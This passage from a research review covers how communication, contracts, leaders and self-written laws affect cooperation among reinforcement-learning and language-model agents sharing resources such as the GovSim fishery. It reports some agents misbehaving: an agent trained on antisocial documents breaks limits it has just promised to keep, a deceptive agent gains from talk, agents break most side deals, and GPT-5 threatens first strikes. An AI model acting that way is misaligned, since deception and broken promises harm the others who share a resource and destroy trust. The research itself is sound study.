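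Suppose a listener turns left 90 percent of the time after one symbol and 10 percent after another. The sender uses each symbol half the time, so the listener turns left 50 percent of the time overall. The influence of either symbol is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the listener ignores the symbols, the influence is 0.

Agents earned the influence reward only for their choice of messages, and their other actions were still trained on apples alone. Jaques and colleagues argue that listeners would therefore respond only to messages that helped them collect apples, so a sender could gain influence only by sending useful ones. In Cleanup, the best results came from training the messages on influence alone, with α set to 0.

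The researchers also tried rewarding agents for influencing others through actions instead of messages. In one version, the program calculated influence directly from the other agents' networks. In another, each agent estimated its own influence by learning to predict how the others would react.

| Training | Final group score, Harvest | Final group score, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Apples only, no channel | 485 | 89 |
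| Influence through messages | 951 | 166 |
| Influence through actions, calculated directly | 1,073 | 190 |
| Influence through actions, estimated by each agent | 588 | 392 |

In both games, groups of agents with a message channel and a reward for influencing others through it scored nearly twice as high as groups with neither. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the channel from that of the reward, but Jaques and colleagues also trained agents with an ordinary channel and no influence reward. For most of the training, these agents scored significantly lower than the ones rewarded for influence, and one agent's symbols had almost no connection to another's next action.

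Rewarding influence through actions, which was calculated directly and used no message channel, also produced slightly higher scores than rewarding influence through messages. The influence reward therefore seems to have mattered more than the channel. The comparison is not exact, because agents in the action version could see what everyone else was doing and only some of them earned the influence reward.

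One agent trained this way in Cleanup moved only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still. Other agents that could not see the apples could tell from its movements whether any had appeared, so moving and standing still in effect served as a two-symbol code without a message channel.

### What the influential messages did

Agents rewarded for influence also used their symbols more consistently than agents with an ordinary channel. The experiment by Lowe and colleagues shows that consistency alone is weak evidence of communication, especially here, because both outputs again came from a shared network. However, the agents with an ordinary channel had the same kind of network, so the network's design cannot explain the whole difference.

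The evidence that agents listened is harder to assess. Jaques and colleagues found a strong connection between symbols and other agents' next actions only at moments of above-average influence, which made up less than 10 percent of the game. They reasonably suggest that listeners respond only when a message is useful. But selecting the moments when messages had the most effect makes some connection likely to appear.

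Agents that were more open to influence also tended to collect more apples. Across 100 training runs with different settings, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This is consistent with the messages containing useful information, but settings that made training go well could have made agents both more open to influence and better at collecting apples.

Agents earn the influence reward by affecting others, whether or not this helps the sender or the listener, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out. Jaques and colleagues accept that agents might influence one another harmfully through their actions. They expect messages to be safer because an agent that misleads its listeners will lose influence over time, but they warn that this may not hold when agents meet only once.

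A group can score highly without its agents having learned restraint. In some runs of Harvest, one agent never learned to collect apples, and the group scored very highly because only four harvesters were left. Jaques and colleagues excluded these runs. They also trained agents directly on the group's total reward. Those agents earned more in total, but their individual earnings were very unequal. In Cleanup, whenever such a group scored more than 20, at least one agent earned nothing.

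These agents' symbols mostly carried information about what they were doing, which could help others choose where to go. That can protect the apples in Harvest, where agents need to spread out as well as limit how much they take. But an agent can follow such a signal without anyone having promised to take less, and these agents probably did not agree on anything like a quota.

### Finding the channel

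Most experiments give agents a communication channel that always works. In *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023), agents must first find the channel. In one task, two agents are in separate rooms. One has to leave by the correct exit, but only the other knows which exit that is, and they can communicate only from working phone booths.

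Agents that wander at random rarely reach the booths together, and they get no reward for doing so until they also have a code. Lo and colleagues therefore added a reward for any connection between what the sender does and what the receiver observes, so the sender is rewarded for getting a message through even if the receiver doesn't act on it. Once the agents could find the booths, a second stage of training taught them a code. The method outperformed existing ones.

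Both agents earned the same reward, so they had a reason to meet and no reason to lie. Selfish harvesters would find it harder to meet because they would lose part of their catch by travelling, much as some Indiana groups had to pay to talk.

### Has anyone repeated the human comparison?

Jaques and colleagues came closest to repeating the comparison of silence and talk from human experiments. They trained agents in a harvesting game with no channel, with an ordinary channel, and with a channel that rewarded influence. The match is not close, because people in the laboratory usually stopped to discuss a plan in a language they already knew, while these agents exchanged single symbols as they harvested. The result suggests that a channel alone does little for selfish learners, but it does not show how they would do with a separate discussion or a way to propose a quota.

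The 2025 and 2026 models by Song and colleagues are more recent, but their players do not share a stock.

A closer test could use the Indiana game or a regrowing fishery, with learners rewarded only for their own catch. Some groups would exchange several messages before each harvest, some would do the same over a channel that scrambled every message, and some would have no channel. If the groups with working messages kept more of the surplus than those with scrambled ones, the content of the messages would explain the difference.

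### Contracts that the agents cannot break

Selfish learners do much better when they can make binding agreements. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell let agents agree in advance to transfer reward to one another under stated conditions. The program then makes the transfers automatically.

One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players lose 2 if both defect and 1 if both cooperate. Suppose that a player who defects against a cooperator loses nothing, while the cooperator loses 3. A contract could make the defector pay the cooperator 1.5. The defector would then lose 1.5, more than the 1 lost by cooperating. The cooperator would also lose 1.5, less than the 2 lost by defecting as well. Each player would then do best by cooperating whatever the other does, so both would lose 1 instead of 2.

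The same idea works in the Indiana game. Suppose all eight players sign a contract that charges anyone who invests more than 4.5 tokens 8 cents for each extra token and divides the money among the other seven. If the others keep to the agreement, an extra token earns a player less than 7.9 cents before the charge, so a breach loses money. If someone does breach, each of the others loses 1.13 cents per extra token and receives 1.14 cents in compensation.

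Christoffersen and colleagues also used contracts in Harvest, charging agents for picking apples where few other apples were left. In groups of two, four and eight agents, learners with contracts could reach cooperative outcomes that they did not reach without them. The team proved that if selfish agents can observe the whole game and choose from a wide enough range of contracts, they achieve the highest total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

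This does not guarantee a fair result, because an agent that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer may keep most of the gain for itself. The contracts also depend on a program that sees every relevant action and never fails to collect a payment. In the Colombian firewood game, by contrast, inspections were rare and the rule soon stopped working.

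## Language-model agents that discuss their catch

Language-model agents, unlike reinforcement learners, can propose a quota in their first message. Researchers often study them in the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*.

### A month at the lake

Five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. The lake starts full, and each month has five steps:

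1. Each agent privately chooses a catch of up to 100 tons.
2. The program removes all the catches at once. If the agents want more fish than there are, it hands them out one ton at a time to agents chosen at random until the lake is empty.
3. A moderator, called the mayor, announces what each agent caught.
4. The agents discuss the results freely in a group chat.
5. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

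The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. Otherwise the run ends after 12 months.

Each agent earns $1,000 per ton, and its goal is to earn as much as it can in the long run. The instructions do not mention a last month, so the agents have no final round to reason backwards from. After each conversation, the program prompts the model for what its agent should remember in later months.

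A full lake holds 100 tons of fish and can supply 50 tons a month, because the remaining 50 double to 100. Each of the five agents can therefore take 10 tons a month, or 120 tons over the year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and they catch nothing more.

An agent loses by emptying the lake but can gain from a smaller breach. If the other four take 10 tons each, the fifth can take the remaining 60, which is half of what it would catch in a year at 10 tons a month. Suppose instead that it takes 20 tons while the others take 10. The stock falls to 40 and grows back to 80, and the group can refill the lake by taking only 6 tons each the next month. Over the two months, the cheat gains a net 6 tons and each of the others loses 4.

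GovSim also has two scenarios with the same arithmetic, one about shepherds who graze their flocks on a shared pasture and one about factory owners who pollute a shared river.

### The scores of 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario. Only five models ever reached the twelfth month, and most of the others used up the resource in the first. GPT-4o had the best survival rate, 53.3 percent: the resource lasted all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. It lasted that long in 7 runs with Claude-3 Opus, 6 with GPT-4-turbo, 3 with Qwen-110B and 1 with GPT-4.

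These totals combine scenarios with very different results. GPT-4-turbo lasted 12 months in all five fishery runs, but in only one river run and no pasture runs. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents have to track only the fish, while the shepherds have to track both sheep and grass.

The fishery never collapsed in runs with GPT-4o, but each agent caught only 71 tons on average, compared with 109 for GPT-4-turbo and a possible maximum of 120.

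Some of the models that failed could do the necessary arithmetic. The researchers asked Llama-3-70B how much each fisher could take without shrinking the stock if everyone took the same amount, and it gave the right answer every time. When they instead asked how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount only 4 percent of the time. In the simulation, it emptied the lake in the first month of every run.

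### What if everyone did that?

Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory, reminding it that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. They based the reminder on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The reminder increased average survival by about 4 months. Llama-3-70B went from losing the fishery in the first month to keeping it for all 12 months in every run, although it still lost the pasture immediately.

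The sentence prompted the agents to think about everyone else and also gave them the limit, which was 10 tons each when the lake was full. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that the benefit came mainly from this number. Prompts with explicit numerical guidance consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that older models benefited greatly from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better without them.

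Understanding the game explained little of the benefit of talking in the experiments with people, but it seems to have mattered a great deal for the weaker language models. The reminder got many groups through the first month, before the agents had talked to one another.

### Taking the conversation away

Piatti and colleagues measured the effect of discussion by repeating the experiment without it for the four models with survival rates above 10 percent. Overuse was about 22 percent higher without discussion.

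That figure is a difference in percentage points. Averaged across the four models and three scenarios, about 24 percent of catches exceeded the sustainable level with discussion, compared with 45 percent without it. The difference was especially large for GPT-4o in the fishery, where agents almost never exceeded the limit with discussion but did so in about a third of catches without it.

Talk had much less effect on how long the resource lasted. The table gives the average number of months.

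| Model | Fishery, talk | Fishery, no talk | Pasture, talk | Pasture, no talk | River, talk | River, no talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 9.6 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

Groups that could talk lasted longer in five of the twelve comparisons, a shorter time in five, and equally long in two. On average they lasted one month longer, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did not catch significantly more either. In the fishery, no model's groups lasted longer when they could talk.

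Overuse can nearly double without shortening a run because the measure counts how many catches are too large, regardless of how much damage they do. An 11-ton catch from a full lake counts the same as a 60-ton one, even though the 11-ton catch does no harm if another agent takes 9. The ablation is good evidence that talk helped these agents keep to a limit, but weak evidence for the stronger claim by Piatti and colleagues that communication was critical for cooperation.

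The ablation may also have removed information about each agent's catch. The mayor reports the catches at the start of the discussion, and Piatti and colleagues do not say whether agents without a discussion still received the report. If they didn't, they could work out the group's total from the change in the stock, but not who had taken what. The missing information could then explain part of the increase in overuse. Among people, agreements in the token-collecting game lasted better when players could see what everyone was doing.

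Another limitation is that the agents cannot talk until after the first catch. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, consider this the main reason that weaker models deplete the lake so early. GovSim therefore cannot show whether those models could have agreed on a quota in time. A similar fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by starting with a round in which agents can only talk.

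### What the agents talked about

Piatti and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to sort the agents' messages into categories. Negotiation made up 54 percent of the messages, sharing information or proposals 45 percent, and making excuses or punishing someone 1 percent. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 62 percent for negotiation, which is also the simple average of the separate results for each model and scenario. The shares are approximate, because one of the researchers checked 100 messages and agreed with 72 percent of the more detailed labels behind them.

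In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable level. In one example, they had caught 49 tons in total, which a full lake can replace. One agent worried that this was too close to the sustainable level, and another suggested a limit of 40 tons in future. Keeping to that limit all year would protect the fish, but the group would catch a fifth less than it could. GPT-4-turbo tended to be overcautious in this way.

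### One agent that takes too much

Piatti and colleagues also tested whether a group could cope with a greedy newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a way to share the resource. A fifth then joined, with instructions to make money and not to care whether any fish remained. The survival rate across the three scenarios fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent.

All of this drop came from the pasture and the river, where three of ten runs had lasted 12 months without a newcomer and none did with one. The fishery survived every time. In one run, the newcomer began with a very large catch, then took less after discussing it with the others. The comparison is not exact because the other four agents also had new instructions describing them as locals who cared about their village.

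A more recent experiment had a much worse result. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented documents that described most users of AI as exploiting other people. They put one of these "antisocial" agents in the GovSim fishery with four agents that had not read the documents. None of the 15 groups reached the twelfth month, and they lasted 3.7 months on average. Groups without an antisocial agent lasted all 12 months in all five runs.

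The antisocial agent took 23 tons on average in the first month, while the others took 10 each. The others objected but could not stop it by talking, and the antisocial agent often exceeded limits it had just promised to keep. This resembles the Indiana experiment in which outsiders who could invest freely ruined the insiders' agreements.

Curvo and colleagues found that talking may help when an agent overfishes by mistake. They grouped one GPT-4o-mini agent with four agents running on DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. In one conversation, after the GPT-4o-mini agent had taken 20 tons, a DeepSeek agent suggested a limit of 10 tons each. The GPT-4o-mini agent admitted that the lake would not recover if everyone took that much, and agreed to the limit. It reduced its catches after such discussions, and these groups lasted 12 months in every run.

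Of three groups with two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek agents, only one lasted. Groups with three or four GPT-4o-mini agents collapsed within the first two months. Even groups with one GPT-4o-mini agent and four stronger GPT-4-turbo agents lasted less than 4 months on average.

Curvo and colleagues conclude that the stronger agents influenced the weaker one through conversation. This is plausible, but they did not run the mixed groups without discussion. The weaker agent, which used GPT-4o-mini, could also see that the others had taken less and that the stock had fallen. When all five agents used GPT-4o-mini, they emptied the lake in the first month, so those runs don't show what the model would have done in the second month without advice.

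### The same sums in different words

Curvo and colleagues confirmed which of the original models succeeded and which failed in the fishery. They also translated the instructions into Japanese, which made little difference to how long the fish lasted. The fish still lasted 12 months with DeepSeek-V3 and one month with GPT-4o-mini, and they lasted 11 months with GPT-4o.

Changing the story made a much larger difference. In a mathematically equivalent version, the agents shared a house and had to remove rubbish before it made the house unlivable. Eight of eleven models lasted 12 months in every run, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models treat avoiding a loss differently from making a gain. Agents in the house also discussed taking turns, which those in the fishery never did. The models may have learned from human writing that people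 take turns with household chores. Whatever the reason, a model's GovSim score is not a general measure of how well it cooperates.

The small number of runs makes the scores less certain too. A model that succeeds 70 percent of the time would succeed in five runs out of five about one time in six. Piatti and colleagues also set the models to always choose the most likely next word, so their runs may have been more alike than separate groups of people would be. Studies still commonly use few runs; *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, uses five per condition.

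Like most GovSim experiments, that experiment also uses one model for the whole team. Identical agents may choose the same catch because they reason alike, which can look like an agreement. *Kant-Q* (2026) uses reinforcement learners in a simplified version of the fishery to illustrate how much choosing alike could help. When the algorithm made all the agents take the same action, each caught the full 120 tons without any communication. No agent could then gain by taking more than the others, so the social dilemma disappeared. When agents chose separately but shared a reward for the total catch, they averaged 113 tons, divided unequally.

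Copies of a language model may act almost alike, though they do not have to. Groups of people lack this advantage, as would agents from several companies managing a fishery. GovSim can show what affects a given model under given instructions, but it cannot replace experiments with people.

### Newer models, with and without talk

Models have improved greatly since the original experiments. In the replication by Curvo and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 agents each caught 119 of a possible 120 tons. Van Erven and colleagues found that models trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio and colleagues found that some recent small models could sustain the resource, including one with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Size doesn't guarantee success, though, since OLMo-3.1-32B agents let the resource collapse half the time in the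 experiments by Kumar and colleagues.

These replications did not focus on whether the newer models needed to talk. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) extends GovSim by giving one agent the right to seize the remaining stock, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends it by letting agents write laws.

In the first month of the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the ordinary Qwen3-32B agents each took exactly 10 tons before exchanging any messages. They found the sustainable limit without discussion, although discussion may have helped them keep to it later.

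Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, removed communication from GovSim but let the agents see one another's past catches. They ran 50 games in each scenario with another recent model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the agents lasted an average of 5.6 months in the fishery, 2.6 in the pasture and 1.4 in the river.

Asking each agent to predict what the others would do increased survival in the fishery to 7.6 months but made little difference in the other scenarios. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent has a reason to harvest first if it expects the others to harvest.

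Agents did much better with a different prompt, which made them reason about the whole group before choosing a catch. Each agent had to state whether one agent's harvest reduced what was left for the others and whether anybody had already divided the resource, then work out a division for everyone. These agents lasted 11.9 months in the fishery, 8.6 in the pasture and 10.1 in the river. They did about as well when they could not see past catches. Silent agents can therefore follow a common plan if they all work out the same one, which is probably easier for copies of one model.

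Recent models from other companies also overused a shared resource when they could not talk. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Four copies of the same model shared an electricity reserve for 24 rounds, with ten runs per condition. Each agent aimed to maintain its own electricity supply. After using its own power, it needed another 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night, so the group needed 11.

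The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full, just as a partly fished stock often grows faster than a full one. The researchers varied how quickly it could refill. In the easiest condition, it could regain up to 13.75 kilowatt-hours a round. This was more than the agents needed, so there was no dilemma, and all three models preserved the reserve.

In the hardest condition, the reserve could replace only 9.17 kilowatt-hours a round, and all three models overdrew it. On average, the reserve was 39 to 58 percent below the level at which it refilled fastest. The agents could have avoided this by using less electricity or putting more of their daytime surplus into the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they gave enough weight to later rounds. The models behaved more like users who gave those rounds little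 weight.

The agents in this experiment could not see what the others had contributed or withdrawn, and no group could talk. The experiment shows that these 2026 models can still overuse a resource they depend on, but it does not show that discussion would have prevented the overuse.

Stronger models can sometimes sustain the fishery without discussion. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o did so for 12 months in 2024, and Yuan and colleagues nearly matched this with a newer model and a better prompt. But newer models do not do so reliably. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B groups that reasoned in the ordinary way without talking lasted 5.6 months. Qwen3-32B groups that talked lasted 12, but this is not a fair test of discussion because the models and prompts also differed. A fair test would run the same recent model with and without discussion, give both sets of agents the same report of past catches, and let the agents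 that discuss do so before anyone fishes. It should also include the strongest current models, since most of those in the 2026 experiments were small or medium-sized.

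## How channels, rules and power change what agents agree

In GovSim, every agent reads the same group chat and then chooses its own catch. Several experiments from 2026 change who can read a message or who decides. Some also let one agent or a majority overrule the rest, so any improvement could have come from the discussion or from that power.

### Public and private messages

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared four communication conditions in a public-goods game in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*. Five copies of one model played 20 rounds, and each received 20 tokens a round. Every token contributed to the common pool returned 0.32 tokens to each of the five agents, so the contributor lost 0.68 while the group gained 0.6. Depending on the condition, agents could send a public message to everyone, a private message to one other agent, both, or neither before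 deciding how much to contribute.

| Average contribution, out of 20 | No messages | Public only | Private only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.7 | 15.1 | 13.5 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 15.0 | 3.3 | 18.5 |
| Grok 3 | 0.4 | 19.0 | 12.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 0.0 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| All six models | 5.9 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 14.7 |
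| Share of decisions to contribute anything | 59% | 92% | 70% | 92% |

Seyedin and colleagues counted any contribution above zero as cooperation. By that measure, cooperation rose from 59 percent in silence to 92 percent with public messages, with or without private ones, but only to 70 percent with private messages alone. The measure misses increases in the size of contributions. Claude agents contributed something in every round even in silence, but they gave twice as much once they could talk in public.

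Gemini was the only model that cooperated less with private messages than in silence, 31.5 percent of the time compared with 55.5. However, it cooperated 96 percent of the time in another set of silent games in the same study. This gap between the two silent sets is larger than the apparent harm from private messages, which makes that harm doubtful. The advantage of public over private messages is more convincing, because all six models contributed more with public messages.

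Seyedin and colleagues suggest that private messages lead to side deals and promises that nobody can enforce, while public messages create norms that agents follow. Agents made side deals in other parts of the study, where they could trade votes for rewards from an elected manager. They kept only 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace. But the games in the table had no manager, so there were no votes or rewards to trade. If side deals made results worse, agents with both channels should also have done worse than those with only the public one, but they did equally well.

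The lack of a shared audience seems a better explanation. If five agents each send one private message, each hears from one other agent on average, and nobody learns what the whole group intends. With public messages, each agent hears from the other four and knows that they have all heard the same messages. This fits Bicchieri's account of social norms among people.

In a conflict game described in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), public messages reduced war overall, and agents cited earlier peaceful rounds as a reason to continue. Yet almost half of GPT-5's public messages contained threats of dominance or a first strike.

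The form of the message also affects cooperation. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports that ordinary language increased cooperation between two GPT-4o agents with selfish instructions, while numerical messages did not, much as bare numbers failed to help students at Brown. But ordinary language reduced cooperation in some pairs with one selfish and one cooperative agent. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) found that communication can also help a deceptive agent. A lone deceptive agent in a group of four earned 7.13 points a round when the agents could talk and 3.76 when they could not.

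### Negotiating over a limited supply

In a public-goods game, agents only have to agree to give everything. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) gave pairs of agents a harder problem in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*. The agents buy materials such as wood and stone from a shared supply. Each has three private projects, which award points for particular combinations of materials, such as 50 points for three units of wood and two of stone. The agents exchange up to five messages each, then buy at the same time. If their combined requests for any material exceed the supply, both earn nothing. A game lasts four rounds.

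The researchers varied how far the agents' goals conflicted, measured as the best joint reward divided by the sum of what each agent could earn with the supply to itself. When this ratio is 1, both can have everything they want. When it is 0.5 and each could earn 100 points alone, the two together can earn at most 100.

| Ratio | Share of best joint reward, silence | Share of best joint reward, talk | Rounds within supply, silence | Rounds within supply, talk |
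|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Nobody enforced the agreements, so the improvement came from talking. But agents have less temptation to overuse the resource in this game than in a fishery, because if an agreement uses up the supply, an agent that buys more than its share ruins the round for itself as well. Talking mainly helped the agents avoid asking for the same things, which silent agents could hardly do because they didn't know each other's projects.

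Even when they could talk, the pairs whose goals conflicted most lost more than a third of the possible reward. Yao and colleagues attribute this to failures of grounding, the process by which speakers make sure they have understood each other. Weak arithmetic does not explain the loss, because the study used only problems that every model could solve alone when it had all the information.

Some pairs settled on a poor plan and kept it. In games where the projects stayed the same, the agents stayed within the supply but missed the best result in 339 rounds. In 29 percent of these rounds, they repeated their previous purchases. Other pairs split a material equally because it seemed fair, although their projects needed different amounts. Almost half of the rounds with an equal split missed the best result.

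The best plan in a single round could favour one agent, so taking turns would often have been both fair and efficient. But the higher earner changed between consecutive rounds only 16 percent of the time, and agents alternated through all four rounds in only 2 percent of cases.

Agents also lost track of what they had agreed. A language model reviewed the transcripts and found an abandoned agreement in 42 percent of the cases where a pair exceeded the supply, though it agreed only moderately well with human reviewers. In some cases, the agent that had proposed a split worked out a new one in its private reasoning without mentioning its proposal. This looks more like forgetting than cheating, since exceeding the supply earned the agent nothing.

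Yao and colleagues tested whether the agents just needed more information by showing both agents all the projects before they talked. They used one pairing, GPT-5 mini and Qwen. The pair's share of the best reward rose from 80 to 85 percent, and poor equal splits almost disappeared. But the agents abandoned agreements about as often as before and were twice as likely to stick with a poor plan.

GPT-5 mini and Qwen pairs reached the best plan less often when one agent's memory was erased between rounds, but Claude pairs did not. Memory may also matter for a growing resource. *MASTOC-LLM* (Tuoti, 2026) simulates three herders who share a pasture and decide each round whether to add or remove cows. In preliminary runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and a DeepSeek R1 model, the timing of collapse depended on both whether messages were switched on and whether memory was. Tuoti describes four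 recurring patterns of collapse, including a "defection cascade" and "cooperative paralysis".

### Leaders who can only persuade

A group can get a clear plan by letting one member propose it. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to GovSim to create AgentElect. Before each harvest, four candidates publish plans for the fishery and the other agents vote. Everyone sees the winning plan, but each agent still chooses its own catch in private. The candidates' instructions range from altruistic (putting the group first even when that hurts them) to competitive (trying to come out ahead of the others). For comparison, some groups have one permanent leader and some have none.

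Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 percent more fish than leaderless groups and survived 128.6 percent longer. The table gives the results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful. A run could last up to six cycles.

| Leadership | Cycles survived | Runs that lasted all six | Total catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 0% | 118 |
| Elected | 4.5 | 63% | 179 |
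| Permanent, prosocial | 5.8 | 90% | 221 |
| Permanent, altruistic | 5.2 | 80% | 182 |
| Permanent, individualistic | 3.2 | 40% | 165 |
| Permanent, competitive | 1.1 | 0% | 101 |

Elected leaders did better than the average permanent leader, but that average includes competitive leaders. A permanent prosocial leader, who aimed to maximize the group's reward, did better than elected leaders. Voting probably helped mainly by keeping bad leaders out, since competitive candidates often received no votes.

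These leaders had no power to enforce their plans, so persuasion must account for most of the gain. The instructions some candidates had to take less cannot alone explain why the groups lasted longer. A group with a permanent prosocial leader contained only one agent with those instructions, and its restraint could not have saved the fish if the other seven had kept taking as much as before.

Timing probably helped as well. Agents in leaderless groups fished before their first discussion, as in the original GovSim, while a leader gave everyone a plan before the first catch. Leaderless groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents emptied the lake in the first cycle of every run, before they could act on any discussion. Groups of the same size with elected leaders lasted 5.6 cycles on average. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents need leaders or elections. An early proposal from any member might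 have been enough, as it was for the students in Jena when one player could write to the others.

### What enforcement adds to talk

In other games, Seyedin and colleagues made one agent a manager, who saw what each agent had contributed and could spend a token to take three from an agent or give it three. Most of the apparent effect of enforcement came from talk. Their summary says Grok went from 16 percent cooperation to 100 percent once a manager could punish it, but it compares groups that could not talk with groups that had both talk and a manager. With talk and no manager, Grok already cooperated 95 percent of the time. Qwen cooperated 62 percent of the time with talk alone and between 56 and 76 percent with talk and a manager, depending on how the group got its manager.

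Their mixed groups are a better test, because those agents could talk with or without a manager. Each group contained five of the six models. With an elected manager, all six groups cooperated at least 99 percent of the time. Without one, the group that left out Qwen did just as well, but the five that included it cooperated only 80.5 to 90 percent of the time. In the groups that also included Grok, Qwen and Grok were giving almost nothing by the last round. However, four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent cooperating without a manager. These groups had only two runs each, but they suggest that enforcement matters most when more than one member remains unpersuaded after talking.

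*Restitution Over Deterrence* describes groups that shared a fishery with one greedy outsider. Talk and social pressure usually failed, and the fish were gone within two or three rounds, although two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider by talking. The groups did 2.7 to 4.3 times better when a majority could vote to return the outsider's catch to the lake immediately. Expelling the outsider or returning the fish later worked less well, perhaps because the stock had already lost a season's growth.

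Preventing breaches may work better than relying on agents to care about their reputation. *CoopEval* tests ways of sustaining cooperation in four social dilemmas where recent models consistently defected when they played only once. According to the summary in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), contracts and mediation sustained far more cooperation than repeated play or reputation. Contracts also helped the reinforcement learners in Harvest.

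### Laws that agents write themselves

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* describes GovSim-SelfGovern, a simulation that lets agents design their own enforcement. After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose a law written as a short computer program. The simulation tests the law on a copy of the fishery and shows the voters what it would do. If a majority approves, the program runs automatically in every later round. A law can limit catches, impose fines, share out savings or expel a member.

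Each of the five agents needs seven fish a round, from its catch or savings, or it starves and leaves the game. The experiment used three lakes and eight models, with 40 runs per condition. Groups without laws could still talk, so the last two columns compare talk alone with talk plus binding rules.

| Lake | Fish it can supply each round | Fish that five agents need | Nobody starved, talk only | Nobody starved, talk and laws |
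|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking | 32.5 in the end | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 28 in the end | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

A group succeeded if it lasted 12 rounds without a member starving, though it could expel members. In the abundant lake, laws raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points. This gain is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035) but not after correcting for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.211). Some of the gain may also have come from agents thinking harder about their catches while writing and testing laws, rather than from enforcement.

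Under fatal scarcity, laws made almost no difference. A full lake could still feed four agents, who needed seven each, or 28 in total, so expelling one member early could have saved the rest. The agents often proposed expulsions but rarely agreed to them. Across all three lakes, catch limits made up 47 percent of proposals, and 35 percent of them passed. Laws to expel a member named on the ballot made up 17 percent, and only 1.6 percent of those passed. Of the 118 such proposals under fatal scarcity, 91 would have removed at least two members, which was more than seemed necessary.

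Agents' votes on expulsion depended heavily on how the ballot presented it. In a separate test, agents voted on different versions of one law. They approved it 8 percent of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove immediately, and 55 percent when the removal would come later and the preview named no one. Most voters on the delayed version knew it would lead to a removal, since two thirds mentioned this when they explained their votes.

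Under fatal scarcity, giving the group a treasury of 100 fish raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. Five agents fall seven fish short each round, so the treasury could cover the gap for 14 rounds if the lake stayed full. Ten of the eleven successful groups kept all their members. Letting the agents reason for longer also raised the rate to 27.5 percent, but all eleven of those successful groups survived by losing members. Adding a dictator who could pass laws without a vote raised the rate to only 15 percent, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

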